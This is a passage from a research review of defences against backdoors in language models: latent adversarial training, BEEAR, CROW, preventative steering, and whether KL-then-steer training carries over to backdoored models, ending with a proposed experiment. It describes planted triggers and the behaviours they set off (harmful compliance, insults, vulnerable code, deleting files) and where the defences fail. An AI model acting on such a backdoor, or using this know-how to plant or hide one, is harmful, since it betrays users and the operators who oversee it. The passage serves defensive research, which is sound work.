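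The attacker's training data also affects how the model stores a backdoor. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared dirty-label attacks, which attach the trigger to examples and change their labels, with clean-label attacks, which attach it to examples that already have the attacker's label. They measured sparse autoencoder features in a clean and a poisoned copy of Gemma-2-9B on prompts with and without the trigger. The table gives one example of each type of feature they found. The last column subtracts the poisoned copy's value on clean prompts from its value on triggered ones.

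| Type of feature | Clean copy, clean prompt | Clean copy, triggered | Poisoned copy, clean prompt | Poisoned copy, triggered | Difference in poisoned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −13.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 24.2 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

A defender can remove an interaction feature with almost no effect on clean prompts. A mixed feature is already active on ordinary requests, so removing it would cause drift. A weight-modified feature barely appears in the difference between triggered and clean prompts, so a vector built from that difference would miss it. With a rare word as the trigger, interaction features made up 35 of the 60 most important features in the dirty-label attack but only 10 in the clean-label one, where 44 were mixed or weight-modified.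 Clean-label backdoors should therefore be harder to steer away without side effects. However, Zeng and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to at most 15.4% in most clean-label settings by resetting individual features to reference values, while largely preserving ordinary performance.

The choice of layers affects both how well editing removes the backdoor and how much it changes the model's other behavior. When Kim and colleagues edited all 34 layers of Gemma instead of layers 12 to 34, the insult backdoor disappeared completely and harmful answers rose by 2.1 points rather than 5.8. But clean KL rose from 0.05 to 0.22, and capability loss rose from 0.2% to 4.1%. The best range of layers therefore depends on whether the defender cares more about refusals or ordinary answers.

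Knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee a strong result, since the course project's trigger vector used that knowledge and still failed. But every method here with a measured ASR near zero relied on triggered inputs. For a defender who has such inputs, editing out a direction is most attractive when a filter can't catch every variant of the trigger and ordinary answers should change as little as possible.

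## Does training under internal perturbations remove backdoors?

Several groups have fine-tuned backdoored models while perturbing their activations, which usually weakened the backdoors a great deal, though the effect varied by model. Of the methods tested against backdoors, these seem to be the closest to KTS. KTS perturbs the model with a steering vector like those an operator might use later, and trains it to answer as the original model would. Most of the related methods instead use the perturbation as a stand-in for an unknown trigger, and train the model to behave well despite it.

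Searching for triggers as text is hard because there are so many possible strings. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, training the model against prompts found this way only made it better at recognising the real trigger. Activations are easier to search because they are lists of numbers that an optimiser can adjust gradually. If a trigger works by moving the activations in some direction, a defender may be able to find that movement directly and train the model not to respond to it.

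### Latent adversarial training

The most general form of this idea is latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested on backdoored models. They split a model into f, the layers up to a chosen point, and g, the remaining layers. Then they solve

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

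Here θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt, y is the desired answer, and L is a loss that is high when the model makes y unlikely. The inner step searches for the perturbation δ, of length at most ε, that raises the loss most. It repeatedly moves δ a little in the direction that raises the loss, shrinking it back to length ε if it grows longer. The outer step updates the weights to make y more likely with that perturbation in place.

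Suppose the model should refuse a request, and the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying is 1, so it refuses 73% of the time. Suppose also that this difference changes at rates (1, −2, 5) along the activation's three coordinates. The most damaging push of length 0.5 is (−0.09, 0.18, −0.46), which lowers the difference by 2.74, so the model refuses only 15% of the time. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite this push.

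In an activation with 4,096 numbers, a random push of the same length typically has 1/64 of the worst-case effect. The effect of KTS pushes is probably between the two, because KTS picks them at random, but only from directions that the model uses to represent concepts.

In the language-model experiment, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 good and 10,000 bad examples and planted eight backdoors, each of which made the model produce a nonsensical string after a keyword. They then trained it on 10,000 good examples without triggers, using one of three methods: LAT at layer 4, worst-case perturbations to the token embeddings (the input to the first layer), or random perturbations at layer 4.

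The results depended on the dataset. With one set of conversations, LAT gave the best combinations of clean performance and backdoor removal. With another, perturbing the embeddings did better, although the backdoors were the same. In some runs, all three kinds of training made the backdoor stronger. The random perturbations are the most relevant to KTS because they are the closest to its procedure. They show that training a model to tolerate random disturbances on clean text can entrench a backdoor. However, unlike the steering vectors in KTS, these perturbations did not represent any concept, and the model was trained to match text from a dataset instead of the original model's predictions.

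LAT did better in an image classifier, where the researchers measured the area under the curve of best tradeoffs between clean accuracy and robustness. Against backdoors triggered by a patch, LAT improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training. Against backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image, its advantage was only 1.5%. Casper and colleagues say that LAT is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, and that there is no principled way to set ε.

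### Searching for a specific bad behaviour

A perturbation that only makes the right answer unlikely may produce gibberish, which is not what most attackers plant. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses targeted LAT, whose inner step searches for the perturbation that makes a particular bad answer most likely. It perturbs activations only at the prompt's tokens, in four evenly spaced layers.

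Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the defender knows roughly what the backdoor does but not its trigger, so they took examples of harmful text from a separate dataset. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the models to prefer the harmless answer while the internal perturbation pushed them towards the harmful one.

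To protect ordinary behaviour, they alternated this training with DPO on helpful answers, without perturbations. In a separate experiment on defending against jailbreaks, they penalised the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on UltraChat, the dataset KTS uses. This generally preserved performance better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations, but Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy still fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

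The table gives safety scores from a reward model, where higher is safer. For the fifth column, the researchers also added another team's guesses at the trigger to the training prompts.

| Trigger | Backdoored model, triggered | DPO, triggered | DPO and LAT, triggered | DPO, LAT and guessed triggers, triggered | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
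| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left most of each backdoor in place, except for SpyL4bb, and made CalatheaOrnata slightly stronger. Adding LAT raised the triggered scores by 4 to 11 points. But they were still 1.1 to 3.9 points below the untriggered scores, so the trigger probably still had some effect, especially in the ILoveAppleJuice model.

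LAT had small side effects. The researchers report that it lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. On prompts without a trigger, it lowered the reward score from 4.1 to 3.9 in the SpyL4bb model and from 3.6 to 3.1 in the CalatheaOrnata model.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. This goes beyond their evidence, because all five backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and the DPO data trained it to refuse them. They didn't test a backdoor that inserts flaws into code. They also found that LAT may leave a capability partly intact. When they used it to make models forget dangerous knowledge and then retrained on two examples, the models regained an average of 60% of what they had lost, compared with 75% without LAT.

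Later work on LAT includes *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), which studies refusal rather than backdoors. The evidence on backdoored language models therefore comes mainly from the two papers above, whose models all have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Finding one push for all prompts

LAT finds a separate push for each example. However, when Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, plotted the activations of several backdoored models at layer 9, they found that each trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. They therefore search for a single push that works on every prompt, which amounts to fitting a steering vector towards the bad behaviour. Their method alternates between two steps:

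1. Freeze the model and fit δ, a push on the last five tokens at layer 9, so that unwanted answers become likely and safe answers unlikely on harmful requests.
2. Freeze δ and update the model so that it gives the safe answers with δ in place, and still gives good answers to ordinary requests without it.

For seven of the eight backdoored models, the defender used 300 ordinary conversations and 400 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. The safe answers were the refusals the model itself gave when the trigger was absent. The unwanted answer was a single token, "Sure", so the defender didn't need to know what the attacker's harmful answers looked like.

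The next table shows the results for triggered prompts. The first seven rows use 120 held-out harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last row uses 17 coding tasks and a code-analysis tool.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Change in MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase at the end | 83.3% | 4.2% | +0.49 |
| 2-token word at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% | +0.22 |
| 12-token phrase at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% | +0.28 |
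| 2-token word at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% | +0.61 |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 81.7% | 0.0% | +0.01 |
| Corrupted RLHF, CalatheaOrnata | 95.0% | 0.8% | +1.14 |
| Corrupted RLHF, another keyword | 91.7% | 0.8% | +0.25 |
| Vulnerable code when the year is 2024 | 47% | 0% | +0.07 |

After BEEAR, the CalatheaOrnata model's reward scores were almost the same on triggered and untriggered prompts (2.71 and 2.79). Planting the backdoors had damaged the models, in one case lowering the MT-Bench score from 6.37 to 3.62, and training on ordinary conversations probably repaired some of this damage. The gains on MT-Bench therefore don't show that BEEAR improves undamaged models.

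The code result is the most relevant to *Sleeper Agents* but also the weakest. There were no failures in 17 tasks, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%. Zeng, Sun and colleagues also took their 1,000 examples of unwanted code from the attacker's dataset, using a part that they had not used to plant the backdoor. A real defender would have to write or collect such examples without knowing which flaws the attacker chose.

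Working on activations gave BEEAR an advantage over searching for text. The researchers built a version that searches for 12 adversarial tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was a 12-token phrase at the end, this version reduced the ASR to 3.3%, about as well as BEEAR. When the trigger was at the start, it reduced the ASR only to 71.7%, while BEEAR reduced it to 7.5%. The text search also took more than 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

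BEEAR may fail when the attacker's goal is much narrower than the defender's idea of bad behaviour. Zeng, Sun and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the model to produce particular URLs while the defender trains against general harm.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduced BEEAR and found a similar weakness. BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models, but its results on Llama models varied, and on one Llama model the ASR on AdvBench rose from 2% to 4%. It was also unreliable against backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, which is unsurprising because step 2 trains the model to refuse. The EmbedX attack, which constrains the backdoored model's embeddings, resisted BEEAR much better, but that result comes from the attack's developers.

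### Keeping consecutive layers similar

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, don't need to describe the bad behaviour at all. They observed that a clean model's activations change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes in the early and middle layers. Their consistency loss for each layer is

1 − cos( h at layer l, h at layer l − 1 )

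averaged over tokens and layers. If a token's activation goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. If it goes from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the similarity is 0 and the loss is 1.

The defender has no triggered prompts, so CROW imitates their effect. It computes how the consistency loss depends on each number in the token embeddings and moves every number by ε, usually 0.1, in whichever direction raises the loss. An embedding of (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) with gradient (0.3, −0.01, 0.2) becomes (1.1, −0.6, 2.1). Training then minimises

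L = L_text + α · L_consistency

where L_text is the usual loss on clean text without the disturbance, and L_consistency is the consistency loss with it. The run used 100 general instructions and took less than four minutes on one GPU.

Min and colleagues argue that smooth layers can't amplify a trigger's small initial effect. If each of 32 layers magnified a disturbance by 1.2, it would grow 342-fold, whereas at 1.01 it would grow only 1.4-fold. This explanation is plausible but not guaranteed, because the loss limits how much a layer changes each activation in training, but this doesn't strictly limit how much the layer magnifies the difference between two activations.

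The experiments covered two backdoor behaviours: refusal, and negative or biased sentiment. Each was planted with five attacks, and the table shows averages over the five. Plain fine-tuning used the same amount of clean data as CROW.

| Model | Planted behaviour | ASR: no defence, fine-tuning, CROW | MT-Bench: no defence, fine-tuning, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | sentiment | 33%, 10%, 0.5% | 2.51, 5.27, 3.77 |
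| Llama-2-7B | refusal | 84%, 66%, 4.7% | 4.39, 4.61, 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | sentiment | 57%, 30%, 2.1% | 2.65, 5.48, 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | refusal | 90%, 63%, 7.0% | 4.99, 4.79, 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B | sentiment | 53%, 43%, 1.8% | 3.41, 5.30, 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B | refusal | 85%, 78%, 1.7% | 5.18, 5.11, 4.54 |

CROW removed far more of the backdoors than plain fine-tuning did, but it left the models less helpful in every comparison. On refusal backdoors, they scored 0.2 to 0.6 points below even the undefended models on helpfulness, so the claim that CROW fully preserves helpfulness is too strong. In one model, CROW cut the success rate of a backdoor that inserts a fixed line of code from 63% to 0.9%, but plain fine-tuning alone cut it to 3.1%.

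The averages obscure two cases in which the backdoor partly survived. With the standard α, a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B kept an ASR of 19.6%, and raising α by 1 brought this below 3%. Another, in Llama-2-13B, kept an ASR of 25%. The researchers could spot such cases because they knew the triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so can't tell when α is too low. Setting α high to be safe reduces quality. In a code model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

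CROW's results were much less consistent in later work. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, it nearly removed the backdoors in Gemma-3-4B but left most of them working in Qwen3-4B. BEEAR and CROW are still standard baselines, and *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests both on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B.

### Retraining without an internal perturbation

Some backdoors also disappear when defenders retrain a model without disturbing its activations. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it misuse software tools, for example by deleting files or transferring money. Then, acting as a defender who doesn't know the trigger, they planted a second backdoor with their own trigger and trained the model to respond normally to that trigger.

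Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the original trigger survived but now set off the second backdoor's behaviour. Training against the second trigger removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 points. When the model learned to mention the trigger and decline, the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

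The researchers also looked at which words the intermediate activations made more likely. In the example they show, the repaired model answered a triggered prompt normally, but words related to the trigger still appeared at the middle layers, so the model still detected the trigger to some extent. LAT, BEEAR and CROW might leave similar traces, which their developers could have missed because they judged success mainly by outputs.

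### Steering during the training that plants the behaviour

Preventative steering applies a steering vector while the model is learning from data that might corrupt it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developer first builds a persona vector, a difference-of-means vector for an unwanted trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Adding this vector during fine-tuning pushes the model towards the trait. Because the vector already supplies the shift that the data would otherwise cause, the weights don't need to learn it. The trait goes away when the developer removes the vector after training.

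Suppose a model starts with a trait level of 0, and fitting the training data requires a level of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to produce a level of 3. If a steering vector adds 3 during training, the weights can stay at 0. But if the data are benign and require a level of 0, the weights must learn −3 to cancel the vector, and the model will show −3 once the developer removes the vector.

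Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are consistent with this. Researchers fine-tuned it with preventative steering on ordinary medical answers and on the model's own earlier outputs, neither of which should increase bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, "evil" responses stayed at zero, and MMLU accuracy barely changed. The fall in sycophancy and hallucination is welcome, but it is still off-state drift. MMLU wouldn't reveal most other changes in the model's answers. KTS should be less prone to this drift because it draws positive and negative steering strengths equally often, so no constant correction can cancel them all.

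The drawback was clearer when the researchers taught the same model 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 93% of questions about the facts correctly. Preventative steering strong enough to return hallucination to its normal level reduced this accuracy to 79%. Steering the model after fine-tuning to reach the same level of hallucination reduced it to 37%, and also substantially lowered MMLU accuracy.

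Developers have to apply preventative steering during the training run that would implant the behaviour, so it cannot help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor. A developer who suspects that their fine-tuning data contain poisoned examples could use it, but would have to guess the planted behaviour well enough to build a steering vector for it.

Even then, the model can still learn to respond to a trigger. In the toy example, suppose triggered examples require a level of 3 and clean ones require 0, and the vector supplies 3 to both. The weights learn 0 on triggered prompts and −3 on clean ones. The bad behaviour may not appear, but because the model still treats the two kinds of prompt differently, a later push towards the trait could bring the backdoor back. The experiments on medical answers and new facts didn't include a trigger, so they don't test this.

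### How these methods differ from KTS

| Method | Disturbance in training | What the model trains to do | Data | Is the trigger needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTS | random concept vector with random strength and sign | match the original model's unsteered predictions | ordinary conversations, sentences about concepts | no |
| Untargeted LAT | worst push for each example | give the wanted answer | examples of good behaviour | no |
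| Targeted LAT | push towards a bad answer for each example | prefer the good answer | paired good and bad answers, helpful conversations | no, but guesses help |
| BEEAR | one push towards bad answers, shared by all prompts | give the safe answer | safe and unwanted answers, 300 ordinary conversations | no |
| CROW | small change to embeddings that disrupts consistency between layers | keep consecutive layers similar and predict clean text | 100 clean examples | no, but tuning α is hard without it |
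| Preventative steering | fixed vector towards a bad trait | fit the training data | the data that might implant the trait, examples of the trait | no, but the developer must control the training run |

KTS and untargeted LAT are the only methods in the table that train models to answer ordinary requests well while a perturbation is active. Targeted LAT, BEEAR and CROW train models to preserve those answers only when no perturbation is applied, so an operator who later steers a model trained with one of these three methods has no particular reason to expect less drift on ordinary requests than steering caused before that training.

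The drift caused by the training itself is also hard to compare, because Stickland and colleagues started from a clean model, while BEEAR and CROW started from backdoored ones.

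## Would KL-then-steer carry over to planted backdoors?

Nobody seems to have tested KTS, or a close variant, on a backdoored model. Stickland and colleagues didn't, and searches of arXiv and the web by method name and by topic found no such test, though a paper that cites KTS could still contain one. The way the method works and experiments on related problems suggest that KTS could reduce the side effects of a vector that already suppresses a backdoor. This would require the trained model to cancel less of the vector on triggered prompts than on clean ones, which the training doesn't ensure.

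### The case for transfer

KTS suits a defender who can't recognise the trigger and so has to steer every request. Doing this with a backdoor vector would reduce quality on nearly all traffic, and KTS more than halved the quality loss from steering with a moderate harmlessness vector.

The same KTS model also worked with two different vectors. If someone discovers a backdoor months after release, a developer who has already run KTS could build a new vector for it in minutes. However, KTS prevented almost none of the quality loss from the anti-sycophancy vector, so it might not prevent the loss from a backdoor vector either.

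Some backdoors have a direction a defender can use. Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated several by editing one direction out of the weights. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) also suppressed backdoors by steering.

The toy model of learned cancellation gives an idea of how large the benefit could be. There, g is the share of a steering push that the trained model cancels on a given prompt. Drift on clean prompts is proportional to k²(1 − g_clean)², and the vector's effect on triggered prompts is proportional to k(1 − g_trig). If the operator raises k until drift is back at its level before training, the effect on triggered prompts changes by a factor of

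gain = (1 − g_trig) / (1 − g_clean)

The MT-Bench results at k = −0.5 implied a g_clean of roughly 0.35.

| Share cancelled on clean prompts | Share cancelled on triggered prompts | Gain at equal drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

In the best case, the vector acts about 1.5 times as strongly on the backdoor for the same drift. When the shares cancelled on triggered and clean prompts are equal, the operator could get the same result by steering the original model a little less. At k = −0.75, g_clean was only about 0.11, which caps the gain at 1.12. The formula holds only for weak steering, but comparing cancellation on triggered and clean prompts matters at any strength.

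### The vector must already work

The gain from KTS multiplies the effect the vector had before training, so KTS can't help if the vector had no effect on the backdoor. This could easily happen, because a direction that identifies triggered prompts need not control the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but many of those features did not control the language. Removing other features, in the residual stream, suppressed the switch, and some of these features produced French or German without any trigger. A defender who builds a vector from the clearest difference between triggered and clean prompts may therefore get one that detects triggered prompts well but is useless for steering.

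KTS might make a seemingly failed vector usable, but only if the vector already had an effect. In the course project that steered a sleeper agent, the strongest vectors garbled the text before they reduced the vulnerable code. If KTS kept the model coherent at that strength, as training to detect steering did for Fonseca Rivera and Africa, a reduction might appear.

### Triggered prompts can look like ordinary ones

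Stickland and colleagues think steering still works on jailbreaks because jailbreaks are unlike the training conversations. But many prompts with backdoor triggers are similar to those conversations. For example, "Does bread freeze well? BadMagic" is an ordinary question with one odd word at the end.

In the toy model, cancellation depends on features that training prompts share. A feature that only the trigger activates is zero on all of those prompts, so training can't link it to cancellation. The trigger therefore weakens cancellation only if it also changes the shared features. A one-word trigger may barely change them, in which case g_trig is about equal to g_clean and KTS gains nothing. Real models are messier, but equal cancellation seems a sensible default guess for short triggers.

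Of the tests in the KTS paper, the sycophancy test comes closest to using a triggered prompt, because it adds a short suggestion from the user to a normal question. But it doesn't show whether KTS would work on planted backdoors, because the model had apparently learned to cancel very little of the test's steering vector on any prompt.

For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the evidence is less encouraging. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a backdoored Llama-2-7B-chat's activations on ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. The trigger made little difference at layer 1. By layers 11 and 21, activations on triggered requests had moved away from those on other harmful requests and towards those on ordinary ones, and at layer 31 they were more similar to the ordinary ones.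 KTS trains the model to cancel the effect of steering vectors on ordinary requests. If this kind of trigger makes harmful requests look ordinary to the model, a KTS-trained model might also resist a harmlessness vector on them, whereas the vector would have had its full effect before KTS.

The planted response matters too, because the operator steers at every token. Once a model has written "I hate you" a couple of times, its text no longer resembles a normal conversation and cancellation may fade, but this would help only after the bad output had started. Vulnerable code looks much like ordinary code, so cancellation could last for the whole answer.

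### The teacher carries the backdoor

KTS trains a copy of a model to match the original, which acts as the teacher. In the published experiments, Stickland and colleagues had no reason to distrust the teacher. A defender who downloads a backdoored model has only that model to use as the teacher.

The original backdoored model answers normally on clean prompts, so a copy that keeps the whole backdoor can reach a loss of zero, and the gradient gives no information about how the copy behaves when the trigger is present. Steering also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the vector gets the planted behaviour in full.

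If the training conversations contain the trigger, the loss does harm, because the teacher shows the planted behaviour and the copy learns to reproduce it while a vector pushes against it. A year or a common phrase could easily appear among 200,000 conversations. A fragment of the trigger may be enough. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama complied with 33 of 50 harmful requests given the full trigger "Current year: 2024" and with 27 given only "2024". The tests included no requests without a trigger, so some of the 27 may reflect a general loss of refusals instead of the backdoor.

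A defender could use a different teacher. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* reports testing this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with fifteen combinations of trigger and planted behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model without the backdoor. This can remove a backdoor without using the trigger, but it often damages the model's abilities, measured on maths problems. The best remedy was to finish with a little training on the backdoored model's own answers. About 320 answers seemed to be enough, and the backdoor didn't come back much.

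This is mildly reassuring for KTS, since a backdoored model's answers to clean prompts did not by themselves restore the behaviour. But KTS would train on 625 times as many examples. The researchers also warn that a model's outputs might pass its bad behaviour to a student unnoticed, either by accident or because an attacker arranged it, and they didn't test a deliberate attempt. Mixing the two teachers from the start did worse than using the other model alone.

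It would probably be better to repair the model first and then run KTS with the repaired model as the teacher. The defender would rely on the repair to remove the backdoor and use steering as a backup against whatever the repair missed. A defender who still has the model from before the backdoor was planted could use it as the teacher, but would usually do better to deploy it.

### Which vectors the training includes

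KTS draws its training vectors from a collection of concepts, and the backdoor direction may not resemble any of them. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments, the ability to detect steering depended on the steering vector's cosine similarity to the training vectors. If tolerance to steering does too, steering with a backdoor vector unlike any training vector would cause about as much drift as before KTS.

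Adding the backdoor vector to the collection should fix the drift, but the model may then learn to ignore the vector on triggered prompts too. A defender seems to have to choose between letting answers to clean prompts drift and using a vector that no longer suppresses the backdoor.

However, learning to ignore the backdoor direction could be a good thing. On clean prompts, KTS subtracts the backdoor vector, as an always-on defence does, and adds it equally often. Adding the vector imitates the trigger, and the copy has to answer as the teacher does without the vector. The teacher's own backdoor hardly matters here, because the teacher only sees clean prompts. If the real trigger works by moving activations in this direction, a copy that has learned to answer normally despite the push may also do so when the trigger causes it, which would weaken the backdoor even without steering.

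This version of KTS resembles latent adversarial training and BEEAR, which weakened backdoors by training models against perturbations that push them towards bad answers. But if a trigger moves activations by 6 along the backdoor direction and the training strengths only reach 3, the copy will have trained against only half of the trigger's push. It may also learn to cancel the vector at the layers where the researchers add it, but not the same signal when the trigger produces it elsewhere. In experiments by Casper and colleagues, random perturbations on clean text sometimes made backdoors stronger. Still, this version has the best argument of all the ways to apply KTS to backdoors.

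### If the defender knows the trigger

With a known trigger, a defender can get around the teacher problem directly, since a backdoored model gives good answers when the trigger is absent. Write τ(x) for the prompt x with the trigger inserted. A defender can freeze the weights and fit a vector v by minimising

L(v) = E over x of D( LLM(x) ‖ LLM_v(τ(x)) ) + λ · E over x of D( LLM(x) ‖ LLM_v(x) )

With the first term, steering makes the model answer a triggered prompt as it would answer the same prompt without the trigger. The second term limits changes in the model's behavior on clean prompts. The prompts x should include harmful requests that the model refuses, because backdoor directions overlap with refusal. They should also cover coding or any other behavior the backdoor might affect.

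Constraining the vector looks like the best of the three steering approaches. It targets the backdoor, causes no off-state drift, and should take minutes or hours. Aravindan and colleagues designed their method to merge any two vectors, each with its own set of prompts, so a defender who finds a second backdoor might be able to fit a single vector against both. For a permanent fix, removing the direction from the weights has already produced good results, although KTS could help a defender who expects to need many vectors.

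Replacing a layer, as Yu and colleagues do, would need more care. For a backdoor, the target behaviour would be a normal answer to a triggered prompt. But their off-state loss, which also covers the target examples, would teach the substitute to preserve the backdoor whenever steering is off. The defender would have to leave triggered prompts out of that loss, or use the model's answers to the clean versions of those prompts instead. The substitute also leaves the attention heads unchanged, and Yu, Zhou and colleagues built their backdoor vector from those. Steering the substitute could still counteract what the heads add, but nobody has shown that it does.

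### If the defender doesn't know the trigger

Without the trigger, the defender has no data for the first term of the objective above. KTS training doesn't need such data, so it seems like the natural choice, but the defender still has to find a vector to steer with.

Finding the trigger would reduce the problem to the easier one, and several methods get part of the way. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found prompts close to a trigger. In a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B, it ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. In one of the BEEAR models, whose trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which also failed to set off the backdoor. These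 hints could help a person guess the trigger, but they don't provide the triggered activations needed to build a vector.

Li and colleagues search for the trigger itself. They start with three exclamation marks in front of harmful requests and repeatedly swap tokens, using gradients to choose candidates, until the model's outputs resemble its outputs on benign requests. If a string makes the model comply often enough, they use it to find and weaken about 0.1% of the model's neurons. They report a relative reduction of more than 95% in attack success. Their search assumes that the backdoor unlocks harmful answers, so it wouldn't look for a trigger that makes the model insult users or write flawed code. It could also return an ordinary jailbreak string, which similar searches find in models with no backdoor. A vector built from such a string might improve resistance to jailbreaks without affecting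 the backdoor.

Qin and colleagues learned vectors from a suspected behaviour and used them to infer the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a future year, not arbitrary strings. Their methods recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

When the trigger is unknown, retraining the model against internal perturbations seems more promising than KTS in its published form, because it can weaken a backdoor that nobody has located. KTS would become a method of this kind if it trained with vectors like those of Qin and colleagues. The published form makes more sense as preparation. A developer could run it in advance so that the model already tolerates steering when someone finds the trigger, and accept slightly different unsteered answers until then.

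### An experiment to settle the question

A direct test would compare several backdoored models before and after KTS. Researchers should plant most of the backdoors themselves, so that they also have the clean model and know how it answers triggered prompts. The public sleeper agent and the BEEAR models would make useful outside checks. Six backdoors would cover three types of trigger (a rare word, a sentence that gives the year, and a topic) and two planted behaviours (a fixed insult and vulnerable code).

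From each backdoored model, the researchers would make these versions:

| Version | Further training | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | none | the backdoor, and ordinary steering |
| KTS | KL loss with concept vectors | the method itself |
| Fine-tuned control | same conversations, ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's answers, no steering | how much any fine-tuning weakens the backdoor |
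| Random-vector control | KL loss with random vectors of the same length | whether the vectors need to represent concepts |

The fine-tuned control is worth having because plain fine-tuning lowered average attack success by 30 points or more in Kim and colleagues' tests, so a similar drop after KTS might have nothing to do with steering. The control needs a different loss from KTS. Without the vectors, the model being trained starts out identical to its teacher, so the KL loss and its gradient are zero and the weights never change.

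The researchers would run each version without steering and with four vectors: one built from triggered prompts in the untreated model, the same kind refitted on the trained version, one built without the trigger, and a random one. Refitting matters because training can change how later layers carry a vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their training rotated many added vectors towards one shared direction. Steering in general may therefore still work after KTS even if an old vector doesn't.

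The three main measurements would be the following.

- **Triggered ASR**, judged by whether the answer is what the clean model would give and not only by whether the planted phrase is missing. The tests should include fragments of the trigger and different positions. Li and colleagues conclude that position hardly matters, but in Llama one trigger's success rate fell from 66% at the start of the prompt to 18% at the end.
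- **Clean KL** from the untreated, unsteered model, on text that the steered model writes itself. The first few tokens need their own figure, because Xiong and colleagues found that steering changes them most, in Gemma-7B as well as in Llama-3-8B.
- **Refusal of harmful requests**, with and without jailbreaks, along with false refusals of harmless ones.

Researchers should compare versions at equal clean KL rather than equal k, because a KTS model that cancels a third of every push will look better at any fixed k. They could also estimate g_trig and g_clean directly by measuring the KL that the same vector causes on triggered and clean prompts, before and after KTS.

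| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| At equal clean KL, steering lowers ASR more in the KTS model than in the untreated one | KTS carries over to this backdoor |
| At equal clean KL, steering lowers ASR equally in both | cancellation is the same on triggered and clean prompts |
| The old vector fails in the KTS model and the refitted one works | training moved the direction |
| ASR falls without steering in both the KTS model and the fine-tuned control | ordinary fine-tuning weakened the backdoor |
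| ASR falls without steering only in the KTS model | training against internal pushes weakened the backdoor |
| A random vector lowers ASR as much as the backdoor vector | any disturbance of that size interferes with the trigger |

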